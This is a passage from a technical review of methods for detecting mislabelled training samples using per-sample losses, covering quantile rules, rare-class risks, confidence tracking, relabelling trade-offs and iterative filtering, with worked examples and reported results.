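A quantile can also limit which samples the model learns from at each step, without removing any permanently. In *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026) draw k samples at each step, compute their losses, and update the model on one sample chosen at random from those with losses at or below the q quantile. Setting q = 1 gives ordinary training on single samples, and q = 1/k always selects the sample with the smallest loss.

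They tested the method on 200 data points with simple models (a cubic curve and two linear classifiers) and corrupted 10% to 40% of the targets or labels. The best q was close to the share of clean data. Always choosing the sample with the smallest loss made almost no progress when k was large, because a sample the model already fits perfectly produces almost no update. For one of the classifiers, a q somewhat below the best value did less harm than one slightly above it, which again favours filtering a little too much over filtering too little.

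Haddock and colleagues also prove that the error shrinks steadily under certain conditions. One is that k(1 − q) exceeds s, the number of corrupted samples in the dataset. Since k can't exceed the size of the dataset, q must be below the clean share, so the guarantee doesn't cover q = 1 − e, the setting they used in most experiments.

A second result shows why it helps to set q below g, the share of clean samples. If every good sample has a smaller loss than every bad one, the chance of selecting a bad sample is at most exp(−2k(g − q)²). With k = 100 and g = 0.95, this bound is 1% at q = 0.8 but 61% at q = 0.9. The proofs assume convex losses, which have no separate local minima, so they don't cover deep networks.

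### Which rule to use

For a one-off cleaning run, the evidence favours checking about 200 random samples and setting τ near the upper end of the confidence interval. If a classifier has too many classes to check separately, the imaginary-class method gives a useful second estimate. A large difference between the two estimates suggests that many wrong labels follow a pattern, and the checked samples should show which classes are involved.

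| Rule | Information needed | When it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantile of m or v | Upper bound on the noise rate | Noise rate above τ, or so far below it that most flagged samples are good |
| k from a hand-checked sample | A few hundred reliable checks | Errors too rare to estimate, or very uneven between classes |
| Class quotas | Noise rate and true frequency of each class | One overall rate applied to classes with different rates |
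| Quantile of recent losses | Noise rate | Wrong estimate of the rate, or losses that change quickly between epochs |
| Losses under random labels | The network's last layer, at a high learning rate | Wrong labels that resemble the true class, and probably very few classes |
| Imaginary class | No noise rate, but two partial training runs | Many wrong labels concentrated in one other class |
| Two-component mixture | No noise rate, but two distinct groups of losses | Nearly clean data, or groups that overlap heavily |
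| Median and MAD with Gaussian components | A majority of normal samples | Strongly skewed losses, as with cross-entropy |
| Quantile inside gradient descent | Noise rate | q above the clean share, or so low that the model stops learning |

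## Good samples removed and bad samples missed

Any threshold on the losses discards some good samples and keeps some bad ones. Coverage and precision measure these errors but weight all samples equally. The good samples that a filter removes often come from a few rare classes, and the bad ones it misses tend to resemble the class on their label. A filter with high coverage and precision can therefore still harm the final model.

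### Hard samples in a controlled experiment

Ordinary datasets don't record which samples are hard, so it is difficult to count how many a filter removes. Forouzesh and Thiran made some classes hard on purpose. They started from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and gave each class one of five levels of difficulty and one of five noise rates from 0% to 40%. About a fifth of all labels were wrong. They built three datasets, each with a different source of difficulty:

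- **Imbalance:** each step up in difficulty halves the number of images in a class.
- **Diversity:** the hardest classes contain only distinct images, while the easier ones contain many altered copies of a few images.
- **Closeness to a boundary:** small changes to the pixels move an image towards another class without changing the class it belongs to.

In the imbalanced dataset, the largest classes had about 400 images each and the smallest about 25. The table shows how five filters performed on this dataset. "Hard samples" are the correctly labelled images in the smallest classes.

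| Filter | Data removed | Wrong labels found | Hard samples kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss, cut at the median | 50% | 69% | 3% | 25.8% |
| Final loss, mixture model | 6% | 10% | 57% | 31.1% |
| Summed loss, mixture model | 17% | 52% | 12% | 30.3% |
| Prediction error and feature angle, mixture model | 41% | 30% | 73% | 32.1% |
| Feature distance and matching predictions, mixture model | 17% | 46% | 61% | 34.9% |

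The final loss comes from the last of 200 epochs. Summing the losses over all epochs gives the same ranking as mean loss.

A filter that ignored difficulty would have kept half of the hard samples at the median cut. Filtering by final loss kept 3%, which is less than one correct image per class on average. Filtering by summed loss did much better on the usual measures. It removed only 17% of the data, and 59% of the samples it removed were mislabelled. But it also discarded 88% of the hard samples. These are only about 700 images, or just over 2% of the dataset, so discarding them barely changes the overall figures.

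The test accuracies show how much these images matter when all classes count equally. The mixture model fitted to the final loss found only a tenth of the wrong labels, yet it led to a slightly better classifier than summed loss, which found half of them. The filter in the fourth row lowered the share of correct labels from 80% to 77% and still led to a better classifier than summed loss. Forouzesh and Thiran give no accuracy for training without a filter, so some of these filters may have been worse than none.

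The other two kinds of difficulty caused much less trouble. Summed loss kept 69% of the hard samples in the diversity dataset, where randomly removing the same amount of data would have kept 79%. In the boundary dataset, both figures were 70%. Rarity is therefore the main risk for a filter based on mean loss, at least in this experiment.

The last row of the table is Forouzesh and Thiran's own method. When training accuracy first reaches 50%, they take each sample's feature vector, the list of numbers that enters the network's last layer, and measure its distance from the average vector for its given label. Hard samples of a class move closer together during training, while mislabelled ones often stay apart because they look different. A mixture model then combines this distance with the share of epochs in which the prediction matched the label. Summed loss gave slightly more accurate classifiers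 on the other two datasets, so the method's only advantage there was a better balance between the two errors. On CIFAR-10N with 9% human errors, however, the method removed 10% of the data and led to 89.9% accuracy, while summed loss removed 30% and led to 86.2%.

### When the network learns the common class first

In a very unbalanced dataset, early losses can reflect how common a label is instead of whether it is correct. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *IOFM*, showed this with two CIFAR-10 classes, horses and trucks. They kept all the horses but only 10% of the trucks, and flipped each label with probability 0.3. The network fitted the majority class first, whether or not the labels were correct, so a small-loss filter would have rejected most of the trucks.

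The expected label counts explain why. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the experiment had about 5,000 horses and 500 trucks:

| True class | Labelled "horse" | Labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| Truck | 150 | 350 |

About 66% of labels are "horse". A network that has learned only this proportion gives every image a probability of 0.66 for horse and 0.34 for truck. The loss is then 0.41 for every sample labelled "horse", including the 150 mislabelled trucks, and 1.09 for every sample labelled "truck", including the 350 correct ones.

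An ideal model, which outputs the true label probabilities for each image, would give correct samples a loss of 0.36 and wrong ones 1.20. The noise is therefore mild enough for the small-loss heuristic to work. The heuristic fails because the network has few trucks to learn from and so takes longer to distinguish the classes, and by then it may have started to memorise individual labels.

Ranking each class separately would stop the filter from removing a larger share of one label than the other, but it would still leave many mislabelled samples. Of the 1,850 samples labelled "truck", 81% are really horses. Removing the worst 30% of each class would leave at least 945 of those horses among the 1,295 remaining "trucks".

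Kim, Choi and colleagues let the network overfit instead of using early losses. For each sample, they find others with the same label and similar feature vectors. They blend the sample's pixels with those of each neighbour in several proportions and average the probability that the network gives the shared label. If the sample is mislabelled, the blended images often pass through another class's region, which lowers the average. They report better detection than methods based on early learning when classes are unbalanced or noise is heavy.

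### What rare samples contribute

A hard sample can improve accuracy even if the model has to memorise it. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated how a network's predictions change when one sample is missing from its training set. Some memorised samples were outliers or mislabelled, but others significantly improved accuracy on test images that looked like them. Feldman and Zhang see this as support for the long-tail theory, which starts from the observation that natural data contain many rare subtypes. A training set may have only one or two examples of each, and the model can't learn the subtype from anything else.

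Suppose 5% of the images a classifier will be used on belong to subtypes that each have only one training example. If the classifier labels 70% of these images correctly when trained with those examples and 30% when trained without them, deleting the examples lowers overall accuracy by two percentage points. Deleting a thousand ordinary car photographs might reduce accuracy less, because thousands of similar ones would remain.

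The argument depends on most labels being correct, and Feldman and Zhang describe memorization as suited to "long-tailed and mostly noiseless data". If the only example of a rare subtype is mislabelled, the model learns the wrong class for that subtype and has no other examples to correct it.

### Removing or upweighting the same samples

Some researchers give more weight to samples with large early losses. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) addresses classifiers that do well on average but badly on particular groups. One toxicity classifier for online comments was 92.6% accurate on average, but only 69.2% accurate on non-toxic comments that mentioned Black people. A model trained in the ordinary way may rely on shortcuts that work for most samples, such as treating certain words as signs of toxicity, and so misclassify samples from groups for which those shortcuts fail.

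Their method has two steps:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, with enough regularization to limit memorization, and list the training samples it misclassifies.
2. Train the final model with extra copies of those samples.

Just Train Twice uses almost the same signal as loss-based cleaning, since with two classes a misclassified sample is one whose loss exceeds ln 2. But it copies these samples, whereas a cleaning filter would delete them.

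Liu, Chen and colleagues tested Just Train Twice on two image datasets and two text datasets. They compared it with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. Group DRO needs a group label for every training sample, while Just Train Twice needs group labels only for a much smaller validation set. According to the abstract in the conference proceedings, Just Train Twice closed 85% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. A later method, *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), retrains only the last layer, with more weight on samples that the original model predicts poorly. It improved on the best published results of methods that train without group labels, using a fraction of the computation.

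Whether to delete or copy the misclassified samples depends on what share of them is mislabelled. In the following invented example of 10,000 samples, the first model misclassifies 300 correctly labelled samples from a minority group and 95% of all mislabelled samples. The last column assumes that the final training set contains 20 copies of each misclassified sample.

| Noise rate | Misclassified: correct / mislabelled | Mislabelled share of misclassified samples | Noise rate after copying |
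|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 / 95 | 24% | 11% |
| 5% | 300 / 475 | 61% | 39% |
| 20% | 300 / 1,900 | 86% | 74% |

At a noise rate of 1%, a filter would delete about three good minority samples for each wrong label. At 20%, copying would produce a training set in which most labels are wrong. Just Train Twice therefore assumes that large losses come mostly from under-represented groups, while loss-based cleaning assumes they come mostly from errors. An engineer can't tell from the losses alone which assumption holds, but can test it by checking a random selection of the misclassified samples.

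Even at 1% noise, copying samples makes errors much more common in the training data. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (Chen et al., 2022) therefore detects and removes outliers before upweighting the remaining samples. Chen et al. found annotation errors among the samples that Just Train Twice upweights, and their method had similar or better accuracy.

### Giving rarely selected samples another chance

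Methods that filter during training can exclude a good sample permanently. Once the filter leaves the sample out, the network no longer trains on it, so its loss stays large and the filter leaves it out again. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, counter this by lowering the score of samples that the network has rarely selected. One version of their score is

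score = μ − σ²(t + σ² ln(2t)/t²) / (n − σ²)

Here t is the number of recent losses in the calculation, n is how many times the network selected the sample over that period, and σ² controls the size of the correction. The first term, μ, is the average of ln(1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2) over the recent losses ℓ. The logarithm limits the effect of extreme values, so a loss of 12 counts as 4.4. The network trains on the samples with the lowest scores.

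With t = 5 and σ² = 0.1, the correction is 0.10 for a sample selected five times and 0.56 for one selected once. A sample with μ = 1.4 and one selection therefore scores 0.84 and ranks ahead of a sample with μ = 1.0 and five selections, which scores 0.90. If the sample is correct, training on it should lower its loss, and it can then stay in the selection even as its correction shrinks. The printed formula fails when n is zero, because the denominator becomes negative and the correction raises the score instead of lowering it. The program presumably handles that case separately.

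Xia, Liu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST after removing 99% of the images of digits 0 to 4 and adding asymmetric label noise. At a noise rate of 10%, its accuracy was nearly 30 percentage points above that of the other selection methods. On a similarly unbalanced set of clothing images, the lead was about 5 points. Even the improved method selected too few of the rare MNIST digits, which were about 1% of the images but 0.60% of the samples it selected, compared with 0.09% for Co-teaching.

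A separate trial run has no such feedback, because the model trains on every sample in every epoch. The correction matters if an engineer cleans the data in several rounds, each starting from the samples kept in the previous round.

### Confidence Tracking

Two samples can have the same loss even though the network is coming to favour the labelled class for one and a different class for the other. Suppose a ten-class network starts by giving every class a probability of 0.1. For an unusual but correctly labelled dog, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.3 and that of "cat" to 0.2. For a cat labelled "dog", the probability of "dog" also rises to 0.3, but that of "cat" rises to 0.4. Both samples now have a loss of 1.20. The probability of "dog" minus that of "cat" has risen from 0 to 0.1 for the real dog and fallen from 0 to −0.1 for the cat.

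Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, use this difference to recover correct samples that other filters reject:

1. At each epoch, subtract the probability of every other class from the probability of the given label.
2. For each other class, test whether this gap tends to rise over the epochs.
3. Accept the sample if the gap rises significantly for every other class.
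4. Train on all samples that either this test or the original filter accepts.

The Mann–Kendall test in step 2 compares every pair of epochs and counts how often the later gap is larger. It ignores the size of the change, so one extreme value has little effect. Ten epochs give 45 pairs, and the later gap must be larger in at least 37 of them to reach the 1% significance level that Pan, Wei and colleagues use. Under the standard form of the test, five epochs are too few to reach that level even if the gap rises every time. Pan, Wei and colleagues start selecting samples only after 30 epochs, so their results don't show how well the test works in a short trial.

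Each cell in the table gives the result of a Gaussian mixture filter on CIFAR-100, first without Confidence Tracking and then with it.

| Noise | Correct samples kept | Precision of kept data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20% | 71.1% → 83.4% | 99.9% → 99.7% | 69.6% → 71.4% |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 63.8% → 82.1% | 98.6% → 96.5% | 65.3% → 68.8% |
| Human errors, 40% | 72.8% → 84.6% | 89.5% → 87.0% | 60.2% → 62.7% |

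The method recovers many good samples but also some bad ones. For every 100 correct samples added, the kept data gained about 12 mislabelled ones under asymmetric noise and about 35 under human errors. Accuracy still rose in both cases. The benefit was smaller for filters that already use more information than the loss. With the average margin, accuracy under human errors rose only from 61.8% to 62.1%.

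Pan, Wei and colleagues also tested the confidence-bound method of Xia, Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its average accuracy over eight noise settings was 75.8%, compared with 76.0% for Co-teaching, so it may only have an advantage on unbalanced data. Pan, Wei and colleagues did not test Confidence Tracking on unbalanced classes, where it could fail for the same reason the loss does. In the horse and truck example, the network at first becomes more confident in "horse" for every image, so the gap for a correctly labelled truck falls.

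### How to notice that good samples are missing

The simplest warning sign is a class that loses a far larger share of its samples than the others. If the filter removes 20% of the dataset, it should remove about 10 samples from a class of 50, give or take 3. If it removes 30, either the class has many wrong labels or the model hasn't learned it yet. Looking at a dozen of the removed samples will usually show which.

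Rare groups within a class are harder to spot, because the labels don't identify them. The engineer can compare flagging rates across other available information, such as the camera, the hospital or the month of recording. For sensor readings, the dates of the flagged windows may show that the filter has removed every yearly shutdown. Without such information, the engineer can group the flagged samples by their feature vectors. A cluster of correctly labelled cars photographed from above suggests that the filter is removing a subtype. The filter should instead flag unrelated images with wrong labels.

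Average accuracy is a poor way to tell whether good samples have been removed, because filtering can remove an entire class of 25 images from a training set of 31,000 with little effect on the average over a test set with the same class proportions.

### Wrong labels that the model learns early

The small-loss heuristic also misses some mislabelled samples, because a network fits some wrong labels almost as soon as it fits correct ones. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* that these wrong labels do the most damage. They gave 20,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images wrong labels that depended on the image. They then trained a network and recorded when it first predicted each wrong label in two consecutive epochs.

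They divided the mislabelled images into five groups of 4,000, from earliest to latest learned, and added each group separately to the 30,000 correctly labelled images. All five datasets therefore had the same noise rate of about 12%. New networks trained on the dataset with the earliest-learned errors had the lowest test accuracy.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues also estimated how much each sample raised the loss on clean validation images. The average score was 4.96 for the 4,000 mislabelled samples that the network learned earliest and 3.01 for the 4,000 it learned latest. The medians were closer, at 4.48 and 3.26. Correctly labelled samples that the network learned early averaged −2.22, so they lowered the loss. Such influence estimates are only approximate for deep networks, but they are consistent with the retraining experiment.

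Mislabelled images that the network learns early usually look like the class on their label, such as an airplane over a large area of sea labelled "ship". In a related experiment with 20% noise, 53.8% of the early-learned errors had feature vectors closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of their true class, compared with 5.4% of the other mislabelled images. The network has to memorise an airplane labelled "frog" individually, but the airplane labelled "ship" strengthens an existing tendency to associate water with ships, which affects predictions for other airplanes over the sea.

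The wrong labels that a loss filter leaves behind can therefore do more harm than their number suggests. If the filter reduces the noise rate from 20% to 4%, the remaining errors are mostly those with small early losses, which are more harmful on average than the ones it removed.

### Early Cutting

Yuan, Feng and colleagues look for these errors with a later version of the model. By the time a network begins to overfit, it may know airplanes well enough to reject the "ship" label that it accepted earlier. Their method, called Early Cutting, has these steps:

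1. Train a network and select the samples whose given labels it learned earliest.
2. Take the earliest two-thirds of this selection, and evaluate them with the network from the epoch at which overfitting begins.
3. Remove a sample if its loss is in the top 10%, the network's confidence in its own prediction is in the top 20%, and the loss is among the 20% least sensitive to small changes in the pixels.
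4. Repeat the process, normally for three rounds, and train the final network from scratch on what remains.

A large loss with high confidence means the later network confidently predicts a class other than the label. The sensitivity test is meant to avoid removing hard samples near a decision boundary, where a small change in the image could change the prediction.

The table shows how the step performed on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, when each method kept 60% of the data.

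| Noise | Extra samples removed | Share of them mislabelled | Accuracy without / with Early Cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 98 | 56% | 89.39% / 89.66% |
| Asymmetric | 191 | 95% | 84.28% / 84.85% |
| Pairwise | 161 | 46% | 84.71% / 85.88% |
| Instance-dependent | 300 | 91% | 83.12% / 84.31% |

The method is very precise under asymmetric and instance-dependent noise, the two types in which wrong labels most resemble natural mistakes. Under pairwise noise, more than half of the samples it removed had correct labels.

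The gains in accuracy are hard to attribute to so few samples. With pairwise noise, the method removed only about 74 wrong labels, yet accuracy rose by 1.2 points. The noise rate of the kept data also fell by more than removing 74 samples could explain, so the two selections must have differed in other ways. These results have no error margins. An ablation that appears to use the instance-dependent setting gives 84.57% for the full method instead of 84.31%, which suggests that some of the smaller differences are due to chance. In that ablation, dropping the loss condition reduced accuracy to 82.36%, below the result without Early Cutting, while dropping either of the other two conditions lowered it by about half a point.

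In broader comparisons, the complete three-round method reached 69.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise, against 67.3% for the best competitor and 61.7% for Late Stopping, the method it builds on. On CIFAR-10N with 40% human errors, it reached 87.4%, against 86.3% for the best competitor. But the complete method also trains two networks that learn from each other's predictions, so not all of the improvement comes from removing early-learned errors. The extra check takes less than 1% of the training time, but the repeated training rounds take about 15 hours on CIFAR-100.

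Early Cutting can cause more good samples to be removed. Yuan, Feng and colleagues warn that with severe noise or very unbalanced classes, it may mistake correctly labelled samples from rare classes for mislabelled samples that the model learned early.

### Human errors

Human annotators make many errors of this kind. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which introduced CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, found that networks memorise human errors faster than synthetic ones. A trial length that works well with randomly changed labels may therefore be too long for human-labelled data.

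Pan, Wei and colleagues attribute this to repeated mistakes, such as trucks labelled as automobiles, which the network learns as a pattern. If such mistakes outnumber the correct labels, the mislabelled samples have lower losses than the correctly labelled ones, as happens under heavy pairwise noise.

However, the useful early period still exists when the labelling errors are human. Pan, Wei and colleagues found that early training steps on CIFAR-10N, in the version with 40% wrong labels, favoured the true class even for mislabelled images. The wrong label overtook it only later. This is an average over many images, so the network could still have learned some of the errors from the start.

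### Unusually small losses

Poisoned samples, which someone has added or altered to make the trained model behave badly, can have smaller losses than ordinary good samples. Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas (2020), in *Picket*, note that poisoned samples tend to lie close together in a few places, because they must influence the model while looking normal. A network fits a tight cluster quickly, so their early losses can be abnormally small. A filter that removes only samples with large losses would keep them.

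Picket therefore removes samples at both ends of the range. It works on tables of data and needs no labels for training its network:

1. Train a network to predict each entry in a row from the other entries, and discard the losses from the first few epochs.
2. Over the next few epochs, record the average loss for each column in every row.
3. Divide each of these losses by the median for its column, so that columns with different units count equally, and add up the results for each row.
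4. Remove rows whose total is below a lower threshold or above an upper one.
5. Continue training on the remaining rows.

In a table with ten columns, a typical row has a total of around 10. A row with random errors has a larger total because its entries are inconsistent with each other, while a poisoned row may have a much smaller one. Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas plot this pattern for one real dataset. They report AUROC values close to or above 0.80 for detecting corrupted data across different kinds of corruption and models.

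They suggest setting the thresholds with a fairly clean validation set, so that the filter removes no more than, say, 5% of the good rows. Without such a set, they look at the histogram of losses and remove the rows in unusual peaks and sparse tails.

A lower threshold is less suitable for an ordinary classifier. Most correct samples soon have cross-entropy losses close to zero, so there may be no separate group at the low end. The threshold would also miss the airplane labelled "ship", because its loss is about as small as those of thousands of real ships. A two-sided filter helps only when the bad samples have smaller losses than most good ones, and even then it may remove very common normal samples.

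### How to notice that bad samples remain

The flagged list doesn't show which errors the filter missed, so the engineer has to check some of the samples it kept. If 8 out of 200 randomly chosen kept samples are wrong, about 4% of the kept data is probably bad. Finding none in 200 only shows that the share is likely below about 1.5%. The selection should include samples with very small losses, since the small-loss heuristic treats these as the safest.

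The engineer can make a second list using a later model. It contains the kept samples that had small losses early on but that the later model confidently assigns to another class. Counting these samples by label and predicted class makes repeated mistakes easier to see. If 60 of 80 are labelled "ship" but predicted to be "airplane", other samples labelled "ship" are worth checking too.

This won't reveal an error so common that every version of the model has learned it. Only someone who knows the correct classes, or a second group of annotators with better instructions, can find such errors.

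An engineer checking for poisoning should start with the histogram of losses. A narrow peak at the low end may be a sign of poisoning, especially if the samples in it are nearly identical or come from the same source. Harmless duplicates can produce the same peak, so the engineer should inspect the samples before removing them.

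## What to do with flagged samples and how to test the result

An engineer can discard the flagged samples, give them less weight, keep the inputs without their labels, relabel them automatically or send them to a person. Discarding takes the least work, and it was enough for O2U-Net and the average-margin method to improve accuracy. But it throws away the inputs, which are usually fine when only the label is wrong.

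### Keeping the input without its label

Gui and colleagues tested two ways to use the same ranking. In one, they trained only on the samples with small mean losses. In the other, they kept the rejected images but removed their labels, and trained with MixMatch, which uses the model's own predictions as provisional labels for them. The table gives test accuracy at the last epoch.

| Dataset and noise | Rejected images discarded | Rejected images reused | Gain in points |
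|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform 0.5 | 87.93% | 93.27% | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, pairwise 0.4 | 86.57% | 88.85% | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 0.2 | 71.84% | 73.92% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 0.8 | 38.04% | 49.17% | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-100, pairwise 0.4 | 53.25% | 53.65% | 0.4 |

Reuse helped most where the filter rejected most of the data. At a uniform noise rate of 0.8, the quota formula keeps only 16% of the samples, or about 72 images per class on CIFAR-100. With pairwise noise on the same dataset, the ranking leaves many wrong labels in the kept data, and a model trained on that data probably gives the unlabelled images the same wrong classes.

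Reuse may not explain the whole gain, because MixMatch also trains on blends of images, which can help by itself when labels are noisy. Gui and colleagues also gave less weight to kept samples with larger mean losses, from 1 for the smallest mean loss in each class down to 0.7 for the largest.

Dropping the label suits mislabelled samples better than abnormal ones. If a dataset of digits contained a picture of a dog, MixMatch would still assign it a digit.

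### Lowering the weight

Giving flagged samples a low weight limits the damage from misjudging them. At a weight of 0.1, a mislabelled sample contributes only a tenth of its usual gradient, while a hard but correctly labelled sample still contributes to training. Just Train Twice instead adds copies of such samples, which makes sense only if few of them are mislabelled.

Limiting the loss itself is riskier. A loss above the limit counts as a constant, so the sample no longer affects the parameters. Du (2025) tried this in *Step-E* on CIFAR-100N, where about 40% of the human labels are wrong. The limit came from an early epoch, in which about 45% of the losses exceeded it. Accuracy was 9.9%, compared with 43.3% for ordinary training, probably because the limit cut off many samples before the network had learned their classes.

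### Automatic relabelling

Relabelling can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a share p of the flagged samples is mislabelled, and the program finds the true class for a share a of those. It also gives every correctly labelled sample on the list a wrong label. Afterwards, a share 1 − pa of the flagged samples is wrong, compared with p before, so relabelling helps only if

p > 1 / (1 + a)

Relabelling every flagged sample reduces the number of label errors only if more than half are mislabelled, even if the program always finds the true class for those. The quantile rule can fall far short of that. If it flags 578 bad samples and 1,422 good ones, relabelling them all fixes at most 578 errors and creates 1,422.

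Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured how often a proposed label is right. Their method compares which parameters a sample would change under its given label and under the most similar other class. If the other class fits better, the method flags the sample and proposes that class as the new label. Across 19 settings, the proposed label was correct for 39% to 93% of the wrongly labelled samples, with a median of 73%. At that median, relabelling every flagged sample corrects more labels than it spoils only if more than 58% of the flagged samples are wrongly labelled.

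A safer rule also considers how likely the suspected labelling mistake is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sample with label j truly belongs to class i is proportional to the model's probability for class i times T(i,j), the probability that annotators give label j to a sample of class i. Suppose annotators label 5% of cars as trucks and 90% of trucks correctly. If the model gives a photograph labelled "truck" a probability of 0.6 for car and 0.4 for truck, the products are 0.03 and 0.36, so the label should stay. If the model gives 0.97 for car and 0.03 for truck, the products are 0.049 and 0.027, so car is more likely.

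*A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) combines the model's predictions with an estimate of the noise in this way. On a noisy version of AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, relabelling raised the accuracy of a newly trained classifier from 71.17% to 75.50%. Two competing correction methods reached 73.07% and 73.40%.

### A review budget

Human review avoids many of these new errors, but reviewers make mistakes too. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites day-to-day error rates of 3% to 5% for radiologists, and disagreement between them of nearly 25% on some tasks.

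Suppose 1,200 of 20,000 images have wrong labels, and an engineer has time to check 800. The engineer checks 200 random images to estimate the noise rate, and uses the other 600 checks on the images with the largest scores. If 70% of those 600 are mislabelled, the engineer finds 420 wrong labels, compared with about 36 in 600 random images.

Now suppose the reviewer gets 4% of images wrong. The reviewer corrects about 403 of the 420 wrong labels and spoils about 7 of the 180 correct ones, which leaves 804 errors in the dataset. If the same person relabelled all 20,000 images, about 800 would be wrong. The 600 targeted checks therefore leave almost as few errors as 20,000 checks would, because the reviewer sees far fewer correct labels and so spoils fewer of them.

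The engineer can work down the ranking in batches of 100 and stop when the share of wrong labels in a batch approaches the overall noise rate of 6%. Ambiguous images need a second reviewer. In one set of CIFAR-10 labels that Li, Fan and colleagues studied, 62% of the wrong labels but only 10% of the correct ones were on images where fewer than 90% of annotators had chosen the true class.

### Removing samples in several rounds

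After the worst samples are gone, a model may learn the classes better and expose errors that it missed before. Deng, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *MisDetect*, build a detector on this idea:

1. Train for three epochs and compute every sample's loss.
2. Put samples more than one standard deviation above the mean loss in a "dirty" pool, and those more than one below it in a "clean" pool.
3. Train a model on the clean pool, and estimate how much adding each dirty sample would change its parameters.
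4. Remove a fixed number of the samples with the largest estimated changes, and return to step 1.
5. Stop when the entropy of the losses has risen for three epochs in a row.
6. Train a classifier on the samples identified so far, and use it to judge the rest.

Entropy here measures how evenly the total loss is spread over the samples. If 100 samples have equal losses, entropy is ln 100 = 4.6, and if the whole loss is split equally among 20 of them, it is ln 20 = 3.0. Entropy falls while the model learns the correctly labelled samples and rises once the model starts to fit the wrong labels. The number of samples removed per round depends on a rough estimate of the noise rate, and is 4% of the data for a rate between 10% and 30%.

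The full method detected wrong labels with an F1 score of 0.86 on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, compared with 0.62 for a single three-epoch round. On a table of hotel bookings, the scores were 0.69 and 0.62. The extra rounds explain only part of the difference, because the single-round version also lacks steps 3 and 6. On census data, step 3 added about 3 points and step 6 added 7.6. A single removal can also work well after a longer run, as in O2U-Net. Deng and colleagues measured detection but not the accuracy of a retrained model.

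Du reselects the training data at every epoch by computing the loss of every sample, discarding the samples with the largest losses, and training for one epoch on the rest. The share discarded is zero for the first 10 of 60 epochs, then grows steadily to about 45%, which is five percentage points above the true noise rate.

| Method on CIFAR-100N | Test accuracy | F1 for finding wrong labels | Extra time per epoch |
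|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.3% | – | – |
| One removal after epoch 10 | 43.9% | 62.4% | 21% |
| Reselection at every epoch | 50.4% | 72.2% | 38% |
| Correct labels | 60.5% | – | – |

These F1 scores imply that about 25% of the kept labels were wrong after the single removal, compared with 17% at the end of reselection. However, the single removal was a weak version of the method, because it ranked samples by their current loss instead of an average and then continued training the same network, which had already seen the wrong labels for ten epochs. Du's network also did poorly in general. It reached 60.5% with correct labels, while Gui and colleagues' ordinary training reached 62.6% at its best epoch with 20% noise. The experiment shows that reselection can help, but not that it beats a good trial run followed by retraining from scratch.

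Repeated selection can also reinforce early mistakes, because a rare sample's loss stays large once the model stops training on it and others like it. MisDetect never restores a removed sample or takes one out of the clean pool. The check in step 3 may not prevent a rare sample's removal, because a correctly labelled sample unlike any in the clean pool can still change the parameters a lot.

Du's method recomputes the loss of discarded samples, so they can return to the training set. But a discarded sample's loss falls only if the network learns something useful from similar samples, which is least likely for rare ones. Du acknowledges that the method may drop rare patterns and miss errors that are easy to learn. One precaution is to score all the removed samples with the model from the last round and restore those whose given labels match its predictions.

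### What happened to accuracy after filtering

In the most informative retraining experiment, Li, Fan and colleagues removed the samples their method flagged and, separately, the same number at random. They then retrained with the same settings and random seed. The table shows average test accuracy over five runs with one of their two networks.

| Training labels | Data removed | All data | Flagged samples removed | Random samples removed |
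|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | 5.2% | 94.6% | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | 29.8% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong | 20.6% | 68.9% | 75.7% | 68.9% |
| Food-101N, 18% wrong | 14.2% | 80.3% | 82.2% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 1.2% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 90.9% |

Filtering raised accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average, while removing samples at random changed accuracy by −1.7 to +1.8 points. The gain therefore came from the choice of samples to remove.

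Their method doesn't use early losses, but they also tried removing the samples whose losses were largest at the end of training. Over 11 settings, average accuracy was 77.3% with all the data, 85.8% after removal by loss and 90.2% after removal by their own method. The 85.8% probably understates what early losses can do, because by the last epoch the network had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. On the noisier CIFAR-10N labels, the AUROC of the loss was 0.980 after two epochs and 0.757 after forty.

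The large gains also depend on a weak baseline, since the unfiltered networks trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels. In Gui and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of 0.5, training on the small-loss samples ended 32.7 points above the last epoch of ordinary training but only 3.1 points above its best epoch.

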